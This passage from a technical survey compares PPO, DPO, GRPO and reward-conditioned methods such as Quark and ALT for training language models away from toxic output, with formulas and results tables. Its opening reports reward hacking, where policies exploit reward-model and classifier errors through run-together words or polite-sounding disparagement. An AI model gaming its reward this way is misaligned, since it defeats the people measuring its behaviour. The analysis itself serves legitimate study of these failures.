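In those two runs, the policy reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from its starting point and earned a higher penalised reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 picked its summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". With β = 0.05, a divergence of 85 lowers the reward by only 4.25 points, and the policy evidently gained more than that from the reward model's mistakes. This reward model was already weak, and its choices matched GPT-3.5's on only about 40% of pairs.

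PPO amplifies scoring mistakes from batch to batch. If an odd spelling raises the score, it gets a positive advantage, so the policy produces it more often and the next batch contains more examples to reinforce. Ziegler and colleagues note that optimising a sentiment classifier without the KL penalty would lead to incoherent text.

A toxicity reward leaves less room for extreme drift because it cannot exceed 1. With β = 0.3, a policy whose KL divergence from the base model exceeds 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 incurs a penalty larger than the maximum reward. Exploiting a toxicity classifier may not require much drift, though, since replacing a slur with a courteous insult changes only a few words. In one sample that Lu and colleagues print, the PPO model continues "The reason why the Muslims were unable to" by blaming "their own unwillingness and the lack of understanding", which is disparaging but contains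 no rude word. One sample cannot show how common such text is, and the unmodified GPT-2 sample for the same prompt is about a slaughter.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's new output can improve the policy. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, people preferred a policy trained with continually updated human judgements 71% of the time over one trained with a fixed set. For simpler style tasks, such as writing cheerful text, the updates made no clear difference. Toxicity experiments with Perspective keep the classifier fixed, so the errors that the policy learns to exploit during training go uncorrected.

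### Whole-text and sentence-level rewards

A single score for a whole text also gives little information about which word was at fault. If a 48-token continuation contains one insult, the classifier returns one number, and the value network must learn from many examples which tokens change the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the company DeepSeek, points out that it is hard to train a value network to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

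Wu and colleagues tested a more detailed reward, which they call Fine-Grained RLHF. Their software queries Perspective after each sentence. If $S_j$ is the toxicity score of the first j sentences together, the reward for sentence j is

$$S_{j-1} - S_j.$$

Suppose the scores after three sentences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, starting from 0 for an empty text. The rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, so the second sentence receives most of the penalty. The third receives a small positive reward because its harmless words make the insult a smaller share of the text.

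The three rewards add up to −0.6, while the whole-text reward would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The totals always differ by 1, so both rewards rank finished texts in the same order. Only the timing of the reward changes, so the experiment isolates the effect of more precise feedback on PPO.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with up to 48 tokens per continuation, and averaged three runs. They report the highest toxicity score among 4 continuations instead of the usual 25, so their figures can't be compared with the expected maximum toxicity in other papers.

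| Method | Maximum toxicity of 4 | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 | 0.938 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.932 |
| PPO, whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| PPO, sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

The whole-text reward lowered toxicity by 32%, and the sentence-level reward lowered it by 58%, with almost no loss of fluency. The sentence-level reward also reduced toxicity faster during training, but it required more classifier calls for each continuation.

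Wu and colleagues set the penalty β to 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for the sentence-level one, because these values gave similar perplexity during tuning. The weaker penalty probably explains part of the sentence-level version's lower toxicity. But the whole-text version needed the stronger penalty to stay fluent and still ended with higher perplexity, so the sentence-level reward seemed to give a better trade-off. The evidence for toxicity is entirely automatic, and Perspective provided both the reward and the evaluation scores.

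The advantage may also depend on length. A 48-token continuation has room for two or three sentences, but the 20 tokens of the standard test often hold only one. With a single sentence, the sentence-level reward differs from the whole-text reward only by the constant 1, so it gives no extra guidance.

### DPO and GRPO

Two later methods remove parts of PPO's machinery. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of texts, a preferred continuation $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ for the same prompt. It minimises

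$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For example, if training has doubled the probability of the clean continuation and halved that of the toxic one, the bracket with β = 0.5 is 0.5 × log 4 ≈ 0.69. The model then predicts the preference with a probability of two thirds. Further training raises that prediction.

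DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and the policy generates no new text during training. Developers can create toxicity pairs by scoring several continuations in advance and matching clean ones with toxic ones. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the terms for the clean and toxic continuations, so it can fall while both continuations become less probable. Huang and colleagues observed this with summaries. In their tests, DPO was also less accurate than an ordinary reward model at predicting new human preferences, for all three model sizes and all four seeds.

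Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but drops the value network. The policy writes a group of G continuations for each prompt, and every token of continuation i receives the same advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four continuations have rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The three clean continuations each get an advantage of +0.58, and the toxic one gets −1.73. The KL penalty moves from the reward into the loss.

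This saves memory but requires more samples. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO. GRPO also does not identify which word is toxic. In the example, every token of the toxic continuation gets −1.73, including the harmless ones. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls this a serious weakness. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each step of a solution, much as Wu and colleagues scored each sentence.

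Dividing by the standard deviation could cause another problem when reducing toxicity. If four clean continuations have rewards of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A difference of 0.01 in the classifier's score, which is probably noise, produces an advantage almost as large in magnitude as a real insult did in the other group. Since most continuations of harmless prompts are clean, many updates might train the policy on such differences.

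### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Developers now usually combine several methods in post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or agent. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), PPO was the main reinforcement learning algorithm used for GPT-4 and Claude, while GRPO is now the dominant one for reasoning models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described using GRPO to train a large general-purpose model.

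*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, trained the open Olmo 3 models in a typical order. It fine-tuned the base model on example answers, applied DPO to the released fine-tuned model, and then applied GRPO to the released DPO model. The GRPO run used groups of eight and clipping limits of 0.2 below and 0.272 above. The wider upper limit resembles a change in DAPO, a ByteDance system that addresses unstable training and a loss of variety in the output, according to *APPO* (2026).

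Some pipelines still take part of the reward from human preferences. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a model for users' own devices, describes fine-tuning, then learning from a teacher model's probabilities on the student's own text, then reinforcement learning that combines RLHF, automatic checks and task success. In *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a language model judges the answers for GRPO and passes uncertain cases to a second model.

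*GrepSeek* (2026) trains search agents using GRPO with no KL penalty. Removing the penalty would be riskier if a toxicity classifier were the only reward, because nothing else in the objective would favour fluent or relevant text. The toxicity comparisons between PPO and Quark therefore test an older training recipe, although GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and still trains on the policy's own samples.

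GRPO has also reached toxicity research, for a different task. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to rewrite toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. They first fine-tuned on a filtered fifth of about 11,000 human-written pairs, then used GRPO with the reward

$$\lambda \cdot \text{NonToxic}(o) + \text{Sim}(s,o),$$

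where s is the toxic sentence and o the rewritten one. NonToxic is a classifier's probability that o is clean, and Sim measures how close the two sentences are in meaning. Here λ sets the weight of cleanliness and has nothing to do with the λ in PPO.

The similarity term prevents the model from replacing every insult with an unrelated polite sentence. A system can remove toxicity without preserving meaning. Among earlier systems, DetoxLLM produced non-toxic output 95% of the time but scored only 59 out of 100 for similarity, while YOPO produced non-toxic output 82% of the time and scored 89 for similarity. Yu and colleagues report better overall results than earlier systems, using a different classifier for evaluation than for the reward. A model continuing a prompt has no original sentence whose meaning it should preserve, so success at rewriting does not show how well GRPO would reduce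 toxicity in continuations.

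## Conditioning on the reward with a language-modelling loss

In its simplest form, reward-conditioned training has only two labels, toxic and non-toxic, and the model generates text after the non-toxic one. Bayes' rule gives the ideal result. Suppose the training texts are the base model's own continuations y of a prompt x, each with a label c. A model that learned them perfectly would generate text with the probabilities

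$$p(y\mid x,c) = p_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(c\mid x,y)}{P(c\mid x)}.$$

If 4% of the continuations are toxic, the non-toxic label has a probability of 0.96. Conditioning on that label makes each clean continuation 1/0.96 ≈ 1.04 times as probable and gives each toxic one a probability of zero. The model would stop writing toxic text and keep the relative probabilities of its clean continuations the same, but the first attempts fell far short of this.

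### From control codes to toxicity labels

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, with a control code in front of every training sequence. Most codes came from the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular section of Reddit, so they required no classifier and no raters. The loss is the usual one with the code c added to the context:

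$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}, c).$$

The model continued the prompt "My neighbor is" with a complaint about a jerk when given the code for relationship advice, and with a dispute over a swimming pool when given the code for legal advice. Another code, which set the star rating of a product review, is close to a reward token.

Prompting a model with the code for a respectable source does not guarantee clean text. Gehman and colleagues ran CTRL with its Wikipedia code, and the model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was about as high as that of the other unmodified models, near 0.5 or above.

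They also tried a method that uses explicit toxicity labels, which they call attribute conditioning (ATCON). They put a toxic or non-toxic marker before each of about 150,000 OpenWebText documents, continued pretraining GPT-2 on them, and generated text with the non-toxic marker.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
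|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmodified | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| ATCON | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Blocklist of rude words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| DAPT (clean documents only) | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ATCON did slightly worse than banning a list of rude words. The choice of documents probably explains much of this. Gehman and colleagues labelled a random sample, and only 2.1% of OpenWebText counts as toxic, so perhaps 3,000 documents carried the toxic marker. The non-toxic marker preceded ordinary web text, while DAPT trained on the least toxic 2% of the corpus. The labels also described whole documents, and a long article that contains one insult can easily score below 0.5. ATCON was therefore a weak test of conditioning on precise labels that each appear often.

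### The link to the Decision Transformer

Reinforcement learning researchers reached a similar method from another direction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-like model on recorded episodes from video games and simulated robots. At each step t, the model receives the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i.$$

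An episode with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 has returns-to-go of 3, 3 and 2. The training sequence cycles through returns-to-go, observations and actions, and the model learns to predict the actions. As *Decision Titan* (2026) explains, the user can then specify the return the whole episode should reach. The method needs no value network, and Chen and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best comparable methods on Atari games and other standard tasks. *RvS* (2021) places it in a larger family of methods, called reinforcement learning via supervised learning, that learn to act given an outcome.

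For text, the observation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The toxicity classifier gives a reward only at the end, so the return-to-go is the same at every token and needs only one label, at the beginning.

The Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of episodes, without exploring. To make Quark, Lu and colleagues combined the Decision Transformer's conditioning with CTRL's learned codes and a KL penalty inspired by PPO, and added a step in which the model generates new training text.

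### Quark step by step

Quark begins with a pool of continuations that the base model has written for the training prompts, each with its reward. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into five equal groups. The worst group gets the reward token r₁ and the best gets r₅.
2. Train the model on all five groups, with each text's reward token before its prompt.
3. Put r₅ before the training prompts and have the current model write new continuations.
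4. Score the new continuations and add them to the pool, keeping the old ones.

The reward tokens are new entries in the model's vocabulary, so they have no meaning until training gives them one. In the second step, the software maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k) - \beta\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},r_k)\big)\Big].$$

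Here k is a group chosen uniformly at random, and $D^k$ is the set of texts in it. The first term is the ordinary language-modelling objective. The second term pulls the model's next-token probabilities towards the base model's, and β sets the strength of this pull.

The penalty has a simple effect. If q is the distribution of next tokens in group k after a given context, the objective is highest when the model predicts

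$$\frac{q + \beta\,p_0}{1+\beta}.$$

Lu and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the target is about 95% the group's own text and 5% the base model. Suppose the base model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.20 after "My neighbour is such an", and the best group, r₅, contains that context but never followed by "idiot". The target for r₅ still gives the word a probability of about 0.01.

The table follows five invented continuations of "My neighbour is" through two rounds.

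| Continuation | Toxicity score | Reward | Token in round 1 | Token in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a retired nurse | 0.02 | 0.98 | r₅ | r₄ |
| always very loud | 0.10 | 0.90 | r₄ | r₃ |
| a strange man | 0.30 | 0.70 | r₃ | r₂ |
| a lazy slob | 0.75 | 0.25 | r₂ | r₁ |
| such an idiot | 0.90 | 0.10 | r₁ | r₁ |

In the first round, each group contains one text. The model learns to write "a retired nurse" after r₅ and "such an idiot" after r₁. Suppose it then writes five new continuations after r₅, with rewards of 0.99, 0.985, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60. The pool now has ten texts, two per group. The texts with rewards of 0.99 and 0.985 get r₅. The "retired nurse" text drops to r₄, although its reward hasn't changed, because a text now needs a higher reward to get the best token.

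In the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large for 8,000 steps, with 128 texts per step, and sampled new text 16 times during training. The run took about 100 GPU-hours on four Quadro RTX 8000 cards. Quark needs the policy and the base model in memory but no value network, and it has no clipping range to tune.

Without a value network, Quark also doesn't adjust for how hostile a prompt is. It ranks the continuations of all prompts together, so a fairly civil answer to a hostile prompt may land in a middle group, behind thousands of bland continuations of bland prompts. The reward token therefore partly reflects how easy the prompt was to continue civilly.

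### Which parts of Quark reduce toxicity

Lu and colleagues retrained Quark with one or two parts changed and measured the results on validation prompts. The full method scored almost the same on validation prompts (0.194) as on test prompts (0.196), so these results can reasonably be compared with the test score of 0.527 for unmodified GPT-2 Large.

| New text sampled with | Groups used for training | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
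|---|---|---|---|
| best token (full Quark) | all five | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| random token | all five | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| unchanged base model | all five | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| best token | best only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| no token | best only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

When all new text came from the unchanged base model, toxicity still fell from 0.527 to 0.291. Labels alone can therefore reduce toxicity far more than the ATCON experiment suggested. In Quark, each label describes the exact 20-token continuation that follows the prompt, and all five labels are equally common. Quark's model is also larger than ATCON's, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

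Sampling with the best token reduced toxicity further, to 0.194. The toxicity probability fell more sharply, from 0.183 with base-model samples to 0.035 with the full method. Conditioning on the label accounts for most of the fall in the average worst score, but repeated sampling makes toxic continuations rare.

Fresh samples with random tokens hardly helped, and an idealised calculation shows why. It assumes that the model reproduces each group perfectly, and it ignores the KL penalty and differences between prompts. After one round of training, the best token yields the best fifth of the base model's texts. New samples with that token double the pool, so half of it comes from the base model and half from the base model's best fifth. If 1 in 15 base-model texts reach a given reward, then 1 in 3 of the new texts reach it, as do 1 in 5 of the whole pool. The best token therefore now stands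 for the best 1 in 15 base-model texts. Further rounds take it to 1 in 35, 1 in 70 and 1 in 126.

If the new text comes from the base model, the best token always marks the best fifth of that model's text, however large the pool grows. The same happens with random tokens, because a model given all five equally often reproduces the pool it learned from. The two runs ended with nearly the same toxicity, 0.286 and 0.291.

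Sampling with the best token also corrects mistakes. Far more than a fifth of the base model's continuations are clean, so the best group contains no toxic text even in the first round. A perfect learner would therefore write none after r₅, but the actual model wrote some. When Quark samples with r₅ and gets an insult, it returns the insult to the pool under a low token, and the next round of training teaches the model to associate the insult with that token instead of r₅.

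Training only on the best group reduced toxicity most, to 0.115, with a toxicity probability of 0.014. But perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and distinct-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.43, which means the text was much more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the texts in the best group. Each round also trains on the highest-scoring texts from the round before, so the range of phrases can keep shrinking. The lower groups contain much ordinary English, and training on them with their own reward tokens seems to preserve the model's fluency without making the text it generates from r₅ much more toxic.

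The last row of the table is harder to explain. When the software trains only on the best group, the same token precedes every training text, so it carries no information. Removing it should change very little, yet toxicity was 0.263 without the token and 0.115 with it. Lu and colleagues present this as evidence that the tokens are useful, but the two runs may have differed in another way. The table has no confidence intervals. Its large gaps are probably real, but the gap between 0.286 and 0.291 could easily be chance.

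The effects of two settings fit the idealised calculation. With more groups, the best token stands for a smaller and less toxic share of the pool, and Lu and colleagues found lower toxicity but slightly less fluent text. Sampling more often, with the number of training steps held fixed, lowered toxicity and made the text more diverse. They searched a range of 1 to 16 sampling rounds and chose the maximum, so even more might have helped. Their KL ablations changed toxicity very little.

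Toxicity fell under all five tokens during training, including r₁. As the pool fills with clean text, its worst fifth becomes cleaner too.

### When conditioning on a high reward works

A reward-conditioned model imitates the texts that earned a certain reward. The loss does not train it to do better than the best of them. With numerical returns, a user can still request a higher return than any in the training data. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of the Decision Transformer generally request a return above the theoretical maximum to push the model towards high-reward actions. The model sometimes extrapolates usefully, but it has no training examples for such a request. Quark avoids this problem because r₅ always refers to existing text, and fresh sampling keeps improving that text.

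Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out the conditions under which a model delivers the return that the user requests. They start from the same Bayes formula and first assume unlimited data and perfect learning. Let

- α be the smallest probability, over all starting points, with which the training data reach the requested return;
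- ε be the largest probability that an action has an unexpected result;
- H be the number of steps in an episode.

If the request also goes down by each reward received along the way, the average return falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero, and the shortfall is also zero as long as the requested return occurs in the data for every starting point.

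Language-model text suits this theorem well because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and one version of a classifier always gives that text the same score. Human ratings are less predictable. Suppose half the training texts are polite answers that always earn 0.9, and half are risky jokes that earn 1 from one rater in ten and 0 from the others. Only jokes earn a 1, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 writes only jokes, with an average reward of 0.1. PPO maximises the average reward, so it would train the model to write polite answers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a similar small example to show that conditioning can pick the worse action even with unlimited data. A toxicity classifier with fixed scores removes this randomness, but not the classifier's systematic errors.

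The requirement that good outcomes occur in the data is harder to meet. With limited data, the upper bound on the loss from imperfect learning grows in proportion to 1/α. In one of the paper's examples, the learner needs about $10^{H/2}$ episodes of $H$ steps before conditioning on a high return leads to the right first move, which is ten billion episodes when $H$ is 20.

The theorem requires good examples for every starting point, which here means every prompt. Good examples are easy to find for toxicity, since a base model writes clean continuations most of the time, and Quark's equal groups ensure that a fifth of the pool carries the best token. But Quark ranks continuations across all prompts, so some hostile prompts may have none in the best group. The model then has to generalise from other prompts.

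Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied Quark to summaries of Reddit posts. They had the model write 96 summaries of each post and ranked them only against each other, so that every post had examples in all five groups. They describe this change as crucial for training.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that conditioning cannot in general combine the good part of one episode with the good part of another, because every action is labelled with the return of its whole episode. In Quark, if a continuation opens politely but ends in a slur, the polite opening gets the same lowest-reward token as the slur. Methods that estimate the value of each intermediate state can combine good parts from different episodes.

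The experiments agree with the theory. In one, a simulated point had to reach a goal, using training data from a random walk. When a penalty zone surrounded the goal, almost no recorded episode earned a positive return, and the reward-conditioned methods never learned to earn one. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, they did well, though not as well as the best method that estimates values. On a robot-hand task, the Decision Transformer did better than the value-based methods with only 25 human demonstrations, but they matched it when given 5,000. These results all concern learning from fixed data, so they don't compare conditioning with PPO, which gathers new samples throughout training.

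Their paper also compares conditioning with imitating only the best share of the data. This imitation method closely resembles Quark's ablation that trains on only the best group. Conditioning should do better when low-return episodes contain something useful, since imitating only the best share discards them. In Quark, the lower groups helped fluency and diversity, but the model trained without them was less toxic.

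### Words as labels: ALT

Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced Quark's new tokens with ordinary words. Their method, ALT (alignment with textual feedback), sorts continuations by Perspective score into five equal groups, as Quark does, and labels the groups "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". A new token has no learned meaning at first, whereas the word "toxic" appeared in many contexts during GPT-2's pretraining, so the model may learn to use these labels faster.

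ALT uses the language-modelling loss plus two other terms:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x,f) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) - \alpha\,H(p_\theta).$$

Here f is the verbal label, and the entropy H is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. This α is a weight and is unrelated to the α in the theorem. For toxicity, β was 0.05 and α was 0.06. The run had 32,000 steps of 32 texts each, or about a million training texts, the same as Quark. It sampled new text every 2,000 steps.

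The KL term was important for the toxicity task because, according to Abadal Lloret and colleagues, it kept the model from settling on non-toxic gibberish. For summaries and dialogue, they dropped the term without harming fluency. They suggest this was possible because those tasks are better defined and the models had already learned from good examples.

ALT's output was less toxic than the released Quark model's when both were scored with the same version of Perspective, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. ALT was trained and tested on scores from 2023, while the Quark model was trained on scores from 2022. ALT also has an entropy term that the published Quark objective lacks.

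The summary experiment is a fairer comparison because Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained both versions themselves, starting from the same 6-billion-parameter model. Word labels seem to work better than Quark's tokens, at least for summaries. The version with labels from "Excellent" to "Horrible" reached an average reward of 3.58, against 3.52 for the token version, and its reward rose faster during training. GPT-4 preferred the word version's summaries to a PPO model's 50% of the time, compared with 36% for the token version's.

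In a dialogue experiment, GPT-3.5 chose one of four labels for each answer, from "Harmless and very helpful" to "Harmful". Over 20 rounds, the number of answers with the best label rose by 49%, and the number of harmful answers fell by 50%. A version that wrote the same judgements as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2", was worse at distinguishing very helpful answers from helpful ones.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested free-form feedback on summaries, not on toxicity, and it failed. They used GPT-3.5 to write comments on each summary and trained on the comments. After six rounds, the average reward was 2.82, slightly below the starting model's 2.89. GPT-4 chose the new summaries over the old ones 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

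Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. If it praises a summary as concise one time and criticises it as incomplete another, the model being trained learns to write the same text after both praise and criticism, and the praise loses its effect. Free-form comments are also nearly all different, so each appears about once in the training data, whereas each of five fixed labels covers a fifth of the data. The researchers add that small models may struggle with long feedback.

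### Learning from written feedback in 2025 and 2026

A year later, free-form feedback worked in a different setting, mathematics and general reasoning. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, to produce an answer given the question and GPT-5-nano's comment on that answer. To generate a new answer, they put a favourable comment before the question. They call the resulting model a feedback-conditional policy.

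If o is an answer and c⁺ a favourable comment, the ideal result is again Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(o\mid x,c^+) \propto p_0(o\mid x)\,P(c^+\mid x,o).$$

An answer that draws this comment 90% of the time becomes three times as probable, relative to the base model, as one that draws it 30% of the time. Luo and colleagues point out that the same distribution maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c^+\mid x,o)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0).$$

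This is the objective of PPO with a KL penalty of strength 1 and the log-probability of praise as the reward, so conditioning and reward maximisation can in principle lead to the same model. In practice they approach it differently, because the language-modelling loss fits the distribution to examples and does not require computing P(c⁺ | x, o).

In the first stage of training, the model learned from comments on the base model's answers. In the second, it repeatedly wrote new answers conditioned on favourable comments and learned from new comments on those answers, much as Quark does.

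| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Feedback, fixed data | 28.8% |
| Feedback, with new samples | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |

With fixed data, conditioning barely improved on the base model. Nearly all of the gain came from new samples, a much larger share than in Quark's toxicity experiment. This difference fits the theory of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, because a base model writes non-toxic sentences far more often than it solves hard problems.

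The model learned to use the comments. On one test, its accuracy was 68.5% after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a harsh one, compared with 63.8% for the base model. As in Quark, training on bad examples with bad labels didn't stop the model from doing well when given good ones.

Several things may explain why free comments worked here and not for ALT. GPT-5-nano is a much newer judge than GPT-3.5, and a mathematical answer is right or wrong, so its comments are probably more consistent. Luo and colleagues also prepared the data carefully, selecting one correct and one incorrect answer for each question in the first stage and using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano to decide which comments counted as favourable. The method therefore still relied on scores, despite the paper's title. Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower with rougher feedback in the style of ordinary users than with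 professional-style reviews.

Comments about length made training unstable. When the favourable comments praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter ones, received praise for them and shortened them again. Luo and colleagues had to remove such comments. When the aim is to reduce toxicity, comments that praise caution could plausibly push the model towards saying very little in a similar way.

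Feedback can also come after a first attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a model answer, receive a critique and answer again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improved the second answer but hardly changed the first. A model can therefore learn to use criticism well without learning to avoid the mistake in its first answer, and most users give no critique before they see that answer.

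Song and colleagues tested two remedies. In self-distillation, the model learns to give its revised answer without seeing the critique. The training signal is the reward of the revised answer minus the average reward of the first attempts. Comparing revised answers only with each other would give no signal when all of them succeeded. In the other method, the model also learns to predict the critique. Both methods beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. To reduce toxicity with self-distillation, a model would write an insult, read an objection, rewrite the sentence and learn to write the polite version first. Like a PPO model, it would then need no label at generation time.

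In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) group ALT with feedback-conditional policies because both keep the feedback as text during training. They warn that models trained this way may follow a critique even when it is wrong, and they note that there is still no formal account of when written feedback makes learning more efficient or leads to a better model.

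## How far each method moves the model from its base

The difference between the models that PPO and reward-conditioned training produce depends on the reward, the strength of the KL penalty and the errors each method makes. The formulas below omit the prompt because they apply to each prompt separately.

### Reward without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, training aims only to raise the average reward, $\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$. If two good continuations have rewards of 0.98 and 0.97, moving any probability from the second to the first raises the average slightly, so the model that maximises it never writes the second. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal model writes only the continuation with the highest reward, or only those tied for it. Better exploration would not help, and neither would a perfect reward,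 since nobody wants a model that always gives the same answer, however good. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse, with less fluent and less varied text, in translation, summarisation and story generation.

Small differences in reward take time to have this effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, under idealised learning, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with training time. In the simplest version, each text's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. After t units of training, the ratio between the two continuations grows by a factor of $e^{0.01t}$, which is about 2.7 after 100 units and 148 after 500. According to the same paper, a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing its cause, so developers must tune it carefully.

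### The two targets

With the penalty, training maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Since r(y) equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives one:

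$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The term β log Z is the same for every model. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so p* is the only optimum.

Conditioning on a label c has the target

$$p_0(y)\,\frac{P(c\mid y)}{P(c)}.$$

Both formulas multiply the base probability of each text by a factor and then rescale. They give the same distribution when P(c | y) is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Korbak and colleagues make this link for β = 1 and a reward equal to the log probability that a text is acceptable. Luo and colleagues later used the same case for praise.

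The usual toxicity reward is one minus the toxicity score, so it lies between 0 and 1. A logarithmic reward would instead fall without limit as a text's chance of being acceptable approached zero, so the two rewards differ most for the worst texts. Because the usual reward is bounded, it can shift the odds between two texts, relative to the base model, by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This limit is about 148 for β = 0.2 and about 28 for β = 0.3, the value Wu and colleagues used with their whole-text reward.

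Korbak and colleagues also give a target for a yes-or-no rule such as "never curse", $p_0(y)\,b(y)/Z$. As printed, b is 1 for texts that contain a curse and 0 for all others, so the target would include only texts with curses. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) repeats the error. With the two values swapped, the formula conditions the base model on the absence of curses.

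### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations. The base model writes the clean one with probability 0.70, the borderline one with 0.25 and the toxic one with 0.05. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10.

For β = 0.2, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are about 115.6, 20.1 and 1.65. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 80.9, 5.02 and 0.08, and dividing each product by their sum, 86.0, gives the second row of the table. Conditioning on a reward of at least 0.60 removes the toxic continuation and divides the other two probabilities by 0.95.

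| Target | Clean | Borderline | Toxic | Average reward | KL(model ‖ base) | Chance of toxic text in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.820 | 0 | 72% |
| Penalised reward, β = 0.2 | 0.941 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.929 | 0.19 | 2% |
| Penalised reward, β = 0.55 | 0.830 | 0.157 | 0.013 | 0.884 | 0.05 | 27% |
| Conditioning, reward ≥ 0.60 | 0.737 | 0.263 | 0 | 0.858 | 0.05 | 0% |
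| Conditioning, reward ≥ 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.36 | 0% |

Distances are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The last row is also what reward without a penalty would produce.

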